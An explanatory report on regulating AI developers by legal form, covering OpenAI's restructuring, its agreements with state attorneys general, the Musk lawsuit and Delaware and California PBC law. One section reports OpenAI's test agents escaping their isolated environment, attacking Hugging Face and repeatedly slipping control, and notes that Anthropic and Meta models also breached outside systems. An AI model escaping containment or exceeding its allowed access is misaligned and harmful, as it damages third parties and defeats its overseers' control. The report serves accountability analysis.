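# Regulating AI developers by their legal form: public benefit corporations, nonprofits and state oversight

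## The legal forms AI developers take, and what a rule can attach to

In the United States, the founders of a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI) choose its legal form. Most developers are ordinary corporations, which exist to make money for their stockholders. Two of the largest, OpenAI and Anthropic, chose other forms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and a nonprofit still controls it. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public benefit named in its charter alongside the interests of stockholders. The charter, which a company files with a state in order to exist, binds the directors.

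Legislators have to decide whether a company that has promised in its charter to benefit humanity should face more duties than its rivals. Initiative 25-0033, a California ballot proposal from December 2025, would have put such companies under a new state commission. Ballotpedia's *California Establish Public Benefit AI Accountability Commission Initiative (2026)* records that it was withdrawn in February 2026, which left the question open. The duties it proposed were form-based, meaning that they would have applied to a company because of its legal form, whereas most AI law is form-neutral and applies because of what a company builds, sells or spends.

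The promise alone does not distinguish these companies. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares the mission statements of three leading developers, all of which mention benefiting humanity. One belongs to Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of an ordinary corporation, and appears on a web page that Google could edit at any time. Google's 2004 prospectus also featured the motto "Don't Be Evil", which had no binding force, as *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) points out. Anthropic, by contrast, put a similar sentiment in its charter.

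Lévesque doubts that the difference has mattered much so far. She concludes that all three companies settle conflicts between mission and money in favour of money. If she is right, a legislator could infer either that the charter promise needs a regulator to enforce it or that legal form is a poor guide to how a developer behaves.

### How the forms differ

The legal forms differ in who owns the organisation, whom its directors serve, how the tax authorities treat it, and who can sue its directors for neglecting their duties.

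| | Ordinary corporation | PBC | Charitable nonprofit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Stockholders | Stockholders | None |
| Whom directors serve | The corporation and its stockholders | Stockholders, people the company materially affects, and the named public benefit, in balance | The charitable purpose |
| Income tax | Pays it | Pays it, with no special relief | Usually exempt; donors can usually deduct their gifts |
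| Who may sue | Stockholders | Stockholders, who need a minimum holding to enforce the balancing duty | Mainly the state attorney general |

A nonprofit can earn money, pay high salaries and own a business, but it has no owners to whom it could distribute profits. It can also be large. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) relays a New York Times report on the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit at the top of OpenAI. Because a nonprofit has no stockholders to object when directors stray from their duties, the law gives that role to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who supervises charities on the public's behalf.

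The PBC is much closer to an ordinary corporation than its name suggests. Investors own it, it can pay them dividends, and it pays tax like any other company. The main difference is whom the directors serve. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley whom Ortutay interviewed, illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, on Gadinis's account, refusing would have breached the directors' duties to stockholders, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to run a public forum. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the public's interest as well.

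Descriptions of public benefit corporations differ on whether directors may or must balance profit, the interests of affected people and the stated mission. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the form as allowing a board to pursue all three together. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic tells investors that it is required to balance them. Delaware's statute also makes balancing a duty, though such a duty leaves directors a lot of discretion.

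The public also has access to less information about a PBC than about a charity. A tax-exempt nonprofit generally has to file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) that the public can read, but a PBC does not, as Willison (2026) noted when looking for Anthropic's stated purpose. That purpose appears in copies of the company's certificates of incorporation, which the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from Delaware and put online. In 2021 Anthropic's named benefit was to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. The change doesn't imply bad intent, but a state that wants to hold a company to its charter should know that the board and stockholders can amend it.

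### The naming trap in California

The term "public benefit corporation" means different things in Delaware and in California, where many of the leading developers work. A Delaware PBC is a for-profit company with stockholders. California's *nonprofit public benefit corporation*, an older use of the term, has a charitable or public purpose and no stockholders. The state's nearest equivalent to a Delaware PBC is the *benefit corporation*. California also offers the *social purpose corporation*, another for-profit form whose charter names a social aim.

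The official papers on Initiative 25-0033 show how easily the term "public benefit corporation" can cause confusion. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-033* (2026), a fiscal review for voters, uses it in the for-profit sense, for businesses that elect to pursue a public benefit alongside shareholder value. Two weeks later, the California Attorney General's *Initiative 25-0033* (2026), the official title and summary, described the companies covered as those "incorporated as 'public benefit corporations' or nonprofits under California law".

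Taken literally, the second description names one group twice and leaves out every for-profit company, because a public benefit corporation is a nonprofit under California law. If "under California law" applies to the whole phrase, the description also leaves out every organisation incorporated in another state, including OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI's PBC and Anthropic, which are all Delaware entities. The Legislative Analyst's Office described broader criteria based on spending on computing, connection to California, and "public benefit or nonprofit status". A San Francisco company with a Delaware charter could meet all three.

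A drafter can avoid this problem by listing the statutes under which a covered company may have organised, including Delaware's, or by describing the relevant feature, such as a charter that commits a for-profit company to a named public benefit. Using the label "public benefit corporation" alone is sure to cause trouble. From here on, "PBC" means the for-profit company and "nonprofit" means the charity.

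### Which developers have which form

By December 2026 the main American developers looked like this.

| Developer | Legal form | State of incorporation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit | Delaware |
| OpenAI Group | PBC, under the foundation's control | Delaware |
| Anthropic | PBC | Delaware |
| Google (parent company: Alphabet) | Ordinary corporation | Delaware, as of 2025 |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Delaware, as of 2025 |
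| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation | Washington, as of 2025 |
| SpaceX, the owner of xAI | Ordinary corporation | Texas |
| Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | Nonprofit | Washington, as of 2025 |

OpenAI has two rows because it is two organisations, a nonprofit foundation and a PBC called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. When the present structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation held 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation's control therefore comes from special voting rights, not the size of its stake. A duty on nonprofits would apply to the foundation, and a duty on PBCs would apply to OpenAI Group, which trains the models. Neither would apply to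 Microsoft, despite its slightly larger shareholding.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of a nonprofit parent. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and according to the registration statement, the trust has general authority to elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Anthropic added both arrangements, which the PBC form does not require. A statute based only on PBC status would therefore treat Anthropic the same as a PBC whose founder is accountable to no one.

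These companies are too large for a legislature to leave to an experiment. Anthropic ended its first day of public trading in November 2026 with a market value of $1.75 trillion (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*). OpenAI was valued at $852 billion when it filed confidentially for its own IPO in June (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*).

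SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, became the newest of the ordinary corporations developing AI when it took over xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Texas corporation in which Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the share sale. One person's control of a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) may worry a legislator more than anything in a PBC's charter, but a duty based on legal form would not address it.

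Some smaller laboratories are also PBCs or nonprofits. Inflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab launched as PBCs. Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up in Seattle, is a research nonprofit that publishes its models openly. Its budget is tiny compared with those of the companies above it in the table, but a rule for every AI nonprofit would still cover it.

### Four things a rule can attach to

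Every regulation needs a trigger, the fact about a company that brings the rule into play. AI rules have used or proposed four.

A rule can attach to a product or its use. California's SB 243, for example, covers companion chatbots, which people talk to for company or emotional support. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* describes it as requiring disclosures and usage warnings, and as narrower than a bill the governor vetoed. The law is concerned with what happens to the user, so it does not matter who trained the underlying model.

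A rule can attach to the model a developer trains. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as models trained using more than 10^26 computational operations. They must report publicly on matters such as their models' capabilities, risks and safety incidents. The amount of computation serves as a proxy for how dangerous a model might be.

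**The size or spending of the company.** SB 53 has a second tier for large developers, and a California Legislature analysis puts the threshold at $500 million in revenue. Frontier developers above that threshold must also publish a safety framework that sets out how they find and reduce major risks. Revenue is little guide to how dangerous a developer's work is, but it gives some indication of whether the developer can afford the paperwork.

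A rule can apply to a developer because of its **legal form**, as Initiative 25-0033 proposed. Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence* (2025) describes another such proposal, from the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity and the mother of a former OpenAI employee, that would have let a state board reverse a charitable research organisation's conversion to for-profit status. Two of the other three proposals dealt with children's use of chatbots. The last, which the proponent of 25-0033 filed on the same day, would have required AI companies of any legal form to obtain licences for new capabilities.

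Legislators can combine triggers, and they practically have to when one of them is legal form, because companies outside AI are also PBCs. Ortutay lists the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software company Veeva Systems among the PBCs with publicly traded shares. A rule based on PBC status alone would put Warby Parker under an AI commission, which is why 25-0033 paired legal form with a threshold for spending on computing.

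A hypothetical developer, Tamarack, shows how a company can meet some regulatory triggers but not others. Tamarack is a Delaware PBC with its offices in Oakland, and its charter commits it to "safe AI for the benefit of all". It has trained one model with 2 × 10^26 operations, earned $300 million last year, and sells a research assistant to drug companies.

SB 243 does not apply to Tamarack, because a research assistant for chemists is not a companion chatbot. The first tier of SB 53 applies, since Tamarack's model is at twice the threshold, but the second does not, because the company's revenue is $200 million too low. A rule for PBCs that spend heavily on AI would cover Tamarack if it included Delaware PBCs, rather than only companies incorporated under California law, and set the spending threshold low enough.

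If Tamarack launches a companion app, SB 243 applies. If its revenue doubles, the state requires it to produce a safety framework. In both cases, a change in the company's business triggers the duty. If Tamarack's board and stockholders instead vote to remove the public benefit from its charter and become an ordinary corporation, its model, customers and income stay the same, as do the dangers the model poses. Its duties under SB 53 also stay the same, but the form-based duty ends.

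The same comparison works between companies. If a rival had the same model and revenue as Tamarack but an ordinary charter, three of the triggers would treat the two companies alike, and only the form-based rule would distinguish them. A legislator who wants a form-based rule therefore has to justify it by the promise Tamarack made, what it gained by making that promise, or, in a nonprofit's case, the charitable property it holds, rather than by the risk from the model.

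## What nonprofit law demands, and how two states applied it to OpenAI

States already treat charities differently because of their legal form. A charity's directors hold its money, buildings, patents and shares for a stated purpose and may not use them for anything else. Lawyers call this property *charitable assets*.

Suppose a charity exists to run a free library and owns a building that has become valuable. The directors can sell the building or exchange it for shares in a property company, but they must use whatever they receive for the library's purpose. They can't share the money among themselves or pay the donors back. If the charity closes, its remaining assets go to another charity with a similar purpose.

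When a charity converts to a for-profit form, the argument is mostly about price and control. The charity has to receive fair value for what investors take over, and whoever holds that value has to use it for the charity's original purpose. States have handled many such conversions in health care.

### Who enforces the purpose

A private trust usually has a named beneficiary who can complain to a court. A charity's beneficiaries tend to be too numerous and too vaguely defined to do that. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity", which is an extreme case. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents them.

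Few people besides the attorney general can sue over a breach of charitable trust. For charities organised under its own law, California lists who else may do so: the charity itself, its members, officers and directors, people with a contractual or property interest in the assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises, called a relator. This restriction keeps charities from spending a lot of their donations on lawyers, as they would if anyone could sue. Other members of the public who think a charity is misusing its money can complain to the attorney general, but if the attorney general doesn't act, the complaint usually goes no further.

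The attorney general also has to learn of a deal early enough to stop it, because a court can block a transfer much more easily than it can retrieve property from investors who have since paid for it. A California charity must give the attorney general 20 days' written notice before it disposes of substantially all its assets outside the normal course of its work. If it has any assets, it also needs the attorney general's written approval before it becomes a business corporation.

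OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, but California can also supervise it. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI cites the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, which makes the attorney general responsible for protecting charitable assets. The act covers nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI, whose laboratory is in San Francisco, does both. Delaware law still defines the directors' duties, but California can police how they use the nonprofit's property.

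### From laboratory to restructuring

OpenAI incorporated as a nonprofit in 2015 with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and would receive any returns above a cap on what investors could earn. If OpenAI became enormously valuable, most of the gain would in theory go to the nonprofit.

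In 2024, reports emerged that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit PBC. Its first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024. She hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis, and coordinated with Rob Bonta, California's attorney general.

Opponents wrote to both attorneys general. The consumer group Public Citizen argued in *As OpenAI Goes For-Profit, ‘Conflicted and Compromised’ OpenAI Nonprofit Cannot Be Allowed* that OpenAI should pay for its conversion, and that the value should go to a new charity with no ties to the company because the existing nonprofit had repeatedly failed in its mission. On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to investigate and to sue if necessary.

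OpenAI answered on 15 May in its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and disputing their arguments about charitable trust, tax status and remedies. By then it had already dropped the part of its plan that drew the most opposition, so the nonprofit was to keep control of the new PBC. Jennings's office attributes the change to prompting from the two attorneys general. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, claims some credit for pushing Bonta to act.

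This was probably OpenAI's largest concession, and OpenAI made it without either state going to court. OpenAI presumably did not want to sell investors shares in a company whose structure a state might challenge.

The critics had less success over the nonprofit's assets. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* opposed a plan to give the nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the for-profit company. It argued that OpenAI had operated as a for-profit since at least November 2023, with the nonprofit in control only formally. If that is right, giving the same board more shares leaves the charity's wealth with the people who neglected its purpose. The attorneys general nevertheless let the existing nonprofit keep the stake and control.

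### The October 2025 agreements, term by term

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed a memorandum dated 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Each state agreed not to object to the restructuring in return for commitments about how OpenAI would run itself afterwards, but neither granted a licence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of legal advocates that follows the restructuring, counts 20 concessions.

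Some of these terms resemble the form-based AI safety duties that Initiative 25-0033 would have created. They derive from OpenAI's legal form, since neither attorney general would have had this leverage without charitable assets. But they apply only to OpenAI, and Ai2, which is also a nonprofit AI developer, owes none of them.

California's memorandum does not state the size of the foundation's 26% shareholding. Bonta's office instead relied on information from OpenAI that the deal was fair or reasonable to the nonprofit "from a financial point of view". This is ordinary charity law, and it would have applied in the same way whatever OpenAI made.

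The foundation controls the PBC's board through a special class of shares, Class N. The PBC also needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets, issue more Class N shares or create other stock that can vote for directors. The Class N shares are separate from the foundation's 26% financial stake, so it could sell that whole stake and still control the board (Fortune, 2026).

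The foundation's board can also choose to give up control, since California's terms on control last only as long as the foundation holds Class N stock. The company also has large commitments to Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first, and OpenAI contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Control determines who picks the people responsible for safety, but it is not itself a safety duty.

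On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests or any other interest. On other issues, they have a PBC director's usual duty to balance interests.

Suppose OpenAI has finished a model, a rival will launch one next week, and the testers want another month to study a worrying result. Most boards could weigh the lost sales against the risk, but OpenAI's is not allowed to. A director could still vote to launch on the ground that people benefit from having the model sooner, or that OpenAI has to stay ahead to carry out its mission at all. The term bars directors from considering the lost sales but doesn't forbid any particular decision, so anyone who alleged a breach would have to show what the directors had in mind.

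Even so, this is the closest either agreement comes to an AI safety duty based on legal form. It is binding, it concerns the dangers of the technology, and it exists because a charity sits at the top of the company. Its scope is unclear. Fortune pointed out that the company's articles do not define "safety and security decisions", and Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never publicly explained how it reads the phrase. The wording in California's memorandum also covers only the PBC's board and the members of the nonprofit's safety committee. It does not mention engineers and managers, who make most of the day-to-day testing decisions.

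The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board but may attend every PBC board meeting. The committee oversees safety practices in developing and deploying models. It can demand precautions and halt a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the nonprofit and the PBC is supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security.

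Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. But the terms mostly give the committee powers rather than duties. OpenAI must maintain the committee and respect its decisions, but the committee has no specific duty to stop a dangerous model, and the terms include no test of what counts as dangerous.

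**Notice.** The nonprofit must give Bonta's office at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The 21 days begin only when the notice is complete. His office can hire experts to review the proposal at the nonprofit's expense. Changes to the safety committee's authority also require advance notice, but with no set period. Delaware's attorney general also gets advance notice of significant governance changes.

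The memorandum's duty to inform the attorney general gives him time, as the ordinary rule for charities does. It does not give him a veto, so if he dislikes a proposal he has to persuade OpenAI or go to court. The duty protects the safety arrangements only indirectly, by making them hard to dismantle quietly.

**Duration and remedies.** California's memorandum has no end date, and terminating it requires both sides' written consent. The Superior Court in San Francisco hears disputes. The memorandum sets no schedule of fines and no automatic consequence for missing a deadline. On OpenAI's side, only the nonprofit is a party, so promises about what the PBC will do depend on the nonprofit making its subsidiary keep them.

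The more serious threat to OpenAI is that Bonta's agreement not to object was conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate and leaving out no material facts. He also reserved all his rights. If OpenAI had concealed something important, he could argue that his undertaking no longer held. It is much less certain what a judge could then do with a company that has since taken billions from new investors.

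The remaining commitments are mostly about governance.

| Other commitment | Is it an AI safety duty? |
|---|---|
| Keep both headquarters in California, if consistent with the mission and the directors' duties | No |
| Continue to reduce risks to teenagers and others from AI | Yes, but with no standard to measure it by |
| Publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles | Partly; the charter includes a promise to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI |
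| Give the nonprofit the staff, research and models it reasonably needs, free of charge | Indirectly, if the safety committee uses them |
| Appoint a second director who serves only on the nonprofit's board, within a year | Indirectly |
| Have a majority of independent directors on the PBC's board, and independent audit, pay and nominating committees | No |
| Publish a report on progress towards the mission at least once a year | Partly; the terms do not specify any safety content |
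| Make senior PBC staff available to Bonta's office quarterly, and a nonprofit board committee twice a year | It is supervision, and could cover safety |
| Train directors who sit on both boards in their separate duties, every year | No |

CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics were unimpressed from the start. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter's testimony about the two delays is only a partial answer, because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

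### What Musk's lawsuit decided

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and donated $38 million to it, tried to enforce its charitable purpose himself by suing in federal court in August 2024. By the time *Musk v. Altman* (4:24-cv-04722, Northern District of California) went to a jury in Oakland, the main claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. Musk argued that OpenAI and its co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had abandoned the charity's purpose and enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. OpenAI's agreements with the states did not affect the case, because California's memorandum expressly leaves other litigation unaffected.

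After a three-week trial, the nine jurors took less than two hours to reach a verdict on 18 May 2026. They did not get past the first question on the form, which was whether Musk had sued in time (Daily Journal, *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*, 2026). Musk had three years to sue, and he filed in August 2024. The jury found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, so his suit was too late (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026).

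The verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed both claims as untimely. The jurors therefore did not have to decide whether Microsoft had aided a breach. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, they also did not reach OpenAI's defence that Musk had "unclean hands" because he had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though Fortune (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal could be difficult.

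The case established that Musk sued too late, but left open whether OpenAI broke a charitable trust. It also gives little guidance on who else has standing, the legal right to bring such a claim. Musk based his suit on his $38 million donation, and few people have given an AI laboratory that much. His claim reached a jury, which suggests that a major early donor has some chance of a hearing. The case does not help members of the public establish standing, even though the public is the intended beneficiary.

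The time limit may be a bigger obstacle for donors than it appears from the verdict. A charity can drift from its purpose over many years, and its donors may see worrying signs long before they could prove much. Under the jury's finding, Musk would have had to sue before OpenAI announced the restructuring that escalated the dispute. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring this kind of action, and the verdict does not bind him because he was not a party to the case.

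Musk's suit did put evidence on the public record that the two states' reviews had not. Kolter's account of the delays came out at the trial, as did testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Not For Private Gain reports that Taylor called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and described the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to have the last word on safety.

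### How the states have enforced the agreements

On 6 May 2026, during the trial, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition wrote to Bonta asking him to revisit the deal. It requested an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and a review of whether the governance terms guard against conflicts of interest. It also suggested that OpenAI had withheld important facts while seeking Bonta's approval. This allegation matters most because the deal was conditional on OpenAI's information being accurate.

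Later that month the coalition asked him to investigate a contract with the chipmaker Cerebras, Russell reported in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, values the contract at $20 billion and dates it to about two months after the memorandum. It lists Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo as owners of Cerebras shares. Charity regulators have long dealt with self-dealing, so if Bonta found that directors had put their own investments ahead of the nonprofit's interests, he would not need an AI law to act.

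Outsiders can check only some of the terms. Neither the contract that gives the safety committee its approval right nor the agreement on staff and resources is public. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain reviewed each term and marked many as "presumed compliant", which mostly meant that nobody had seen evidence either way. The group found no sign that the nonprofit had hired anyone to help the committee, whose members are part-time directors. It rated the mission-only rule, the provision of resources and the independence of the PBC's board as "potentially noncompliant".

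OpenAI has since met the requirement for a second nonprofit director who does not also serve on the PBC's board. It appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, on 9 September, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors sit on both boards.

*OpenAI Report Card* also accuses OpenAI of removing "safety" from its mission statement during the restructuring, whereas Not For Private Gain rates the mission terms as met. The two assessments probably differ because they rely on different texts. The memorandum protects the mission as written in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, so OpenAI can phrase it differently elsewhere without breaking that term.

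The agreements faced their hardest test in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, and OpenAI needed roughly a week to realise its own models were responsible. There had been warnings before the attack. Not For Private Gain recounts that on 27 June OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

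The agreements were meant to protect safety and security decisions like these from commercial pressure. But the committee's best-known power is to stop releases, and no release was at stake. Its broader oversight covers development, though it is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes. If employees decided to continue, the mission-only rule for directors may not have applied. To prove a breach, a state would need the internal records, and might then find that the board had never considered the matter.

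Bonta's office responded to the attack by opening an investigation in September and serving OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month, as the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records. On 16 November it sued both the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the investigation. According to the state, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reported that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

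The state sued under its public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Neither law depends on a company's legal form, so Bonta could have used both against Meta or Google had their agents done the same thing. He is asking for court orders to change OpenAI's practices and for the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. He also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, whereas the October 2025 memorandum sets no penalties.

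This choice is only weak evidence about charity law, because prosecutors pick the claims that are easiest to prove, and misleading statements to the public are easier to prove than a director's motives. Still, the official with more charity-law leverage over an AI developer than almost anyone else used general business law after the attack. The Iowa Department of Justice (2026) and several counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI about the same attack in August, and they too relied on general business law, specifically consumer-protection and data-privacy law.

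An OpenAI spokesman told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that California's suit seemed to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. Models from Anthropic and Meta have also got into other organisations' systems, which supports his point about the problem, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case the most serious. If a state had brought the claim under charity law, it would have found the complaint about being singled out harder to answer, because that law could not have reached Anthropic or Meta.

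### Where charity supervision stops

Everything described so far depended on the choices of two elected officials, Jennings and Bonta. They could have objected to the restructuring outright or let it through without conditions, and the public would have had little recourse. Their successors will have the same freedom. Two California proposals, the bill AB 501 and the Charitable Research Oversight Board initiative, would have removed some of the attorney general's discretion.

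An attorney general also has other concerns, such as the state's economy. California's memorandum opens with several paragraphs on the jobs, tax revenue and economic activity that OpenAI brings to the state, and its first term concerns the location of the headquarters. These do little for "all of humanity". Bonta may have struck a good bargain for both California and humanity, but a state official who wants a large employer to stay has a reason to go easy on it.

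The attorneys general also have the most leverage before a deal closes. In 2025 OpenAI needed both states not to oppose its deal, and it made concessions. Since then the attorneys general have had to detect a breach, prove it and persuade a judge to act, and much of the relevant paperwork is not public.

The most fundamental limit of this law is that it protects a charity's assets, wherever they go, and those assets need not include any AI. Suppose the OpenAI Foundation gave up its Class N stock, sold its shares at a fair price and put the proceeds into medical research. If a court accepted that this served the mission, the charitable assets would be safe, but the state would then be supervising a large medical funder, and OpenAI Group would keep training models outside a charity's control. The attorney general would have 21 days' notice of the change of control and could contest it, but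 he would have to argue about the charity's purpose and the price, and could raise the danger of the models only where it was relevant to those.

This system doesn't cover a developer that has never held charitable assets. Anthropic has always been a for-profit company, and so has the hypothetical Tamarack. The promise in Tamarack's charter resembles OpenAI's mission, but its money came from investors who expect a return, and no donor gave it anything for a charitable purpose. If its directors ignored the promise, neither Bonta nor Jennings could treat that as a misuse of charitable property, and Tamarack's stockholders would be best placed to object.

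## What a public benefit corporation owes, and who can enforce it

Tamarack's stockholders would have to rely on Delaware law, because Tamarack, like Anthropic and OpenAI Group, is chartered in Delaware. The state's rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of its corporation statute, 361 to 368. They require directors to weigh the public's interests alongside the stockholders', but make that duty hard to breach and let only stockholders sue over it.

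### The duty to balance

A PBC must name at least one specific public benefit in its charter. Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on some group or interest other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. The effect can be artistic, medical, scientific, technological or of several other kinds. This definition easily covers Anthropic's promise to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and would also cover a promise to make better accounting software for dentists.

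The directors must then balance the named benefit against the stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects. The statute does not set weights for these interests, so a board could spend 1% or 60% of the company's profits on the public benefit, and neither figure would be a breach in itself.

A court reviewing the board's choice would mostly look at how the directors made it. They satisfy their duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A stockholder who objects to an informed, disinterested decision therefore has to show that no sensible person could have agreed with it, which is much harder than showing that most would have disagreed.

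Suppose Tamarack's testers find that its research assistant occasionally helps users make a toxic compound. A fix would take two months and cost $40 million in sales. The directors read the testers' report, discuss it for an afternoon and launch anyway, because they think faster drug discovery will save more lives than the flaw endangers. They were informed, none of them had a private interest in the launch, and a sensible person might agree with them, so they have probably satisfied the duty. Waiting two months would also have satisfied it, and a stockholder who sued over the lost $40 million would probably fail for the same reason.

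The balancing duty therefore protects a board that wants to be cautious, but doesn't require any board to be. This protection is valuable if the directors care about safety and have impatient investors. If the directors don't care, the duty may require them to do little more than discuss the issue and record the discussion.

Under section 365, owning stock does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, so a founder with billions of dollars in shares can still count as disinterested when voting on whether a safety measure is worth a fall in the share price. Unless there is some other conflict, or the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. A stockholder who won a balancing case might therefore get a court order,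 but probably wouldn't get money from the directors.

### Reports, and California's stricter version

At least every two years, a PBC must give its stockholders a statement on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards it chose for measuring progress, facts about the results measured against those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board can do all of this itself. A company's charter or bylaws may require it to report more often, publish the statement or use a third party's standard, but Delaware law does not.

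California's Corporations Code asks more of the state's own benefit corporations.

| | Delaware PBC | California benefit corporation |
|---|---|---|
| Required benefit | At least one specific benefit of the company's choice | A material positive effect on society and the environment as a whole; specific benefits are optional |
| Third-party standard | Optional | Compulsory |
| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To stockholders and on the company's website, every year |
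| Who may sue over the benefit | Stockholders above a minimum holding | The company, any stockholder, any director, owners of 5% of a parent company, and anyone the articles or bylaws name |
| Vote to leave the form | Usually a majority of the voting shares | At least two-thirds of each class of shares |

California requires the third-party standard to come from an organisation independent of the company, so a board cannot invent measures it already knows it will meet. But the company still chooses which standard to use.

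California also allows a company to give outsiders the right to sue. If Tamarack were a California benefit corporation, it could name a consumer group in its articles, and the group could then sue it for neglecting its public benefit. Few companies have an obvious reason to do this. Without such a clause, members of the public can't sue in California either. The statute also rules out damages from the company for failing to produce the benefit. Neither state gives its attorney general the supervisory role over these companies that the office has over charities.

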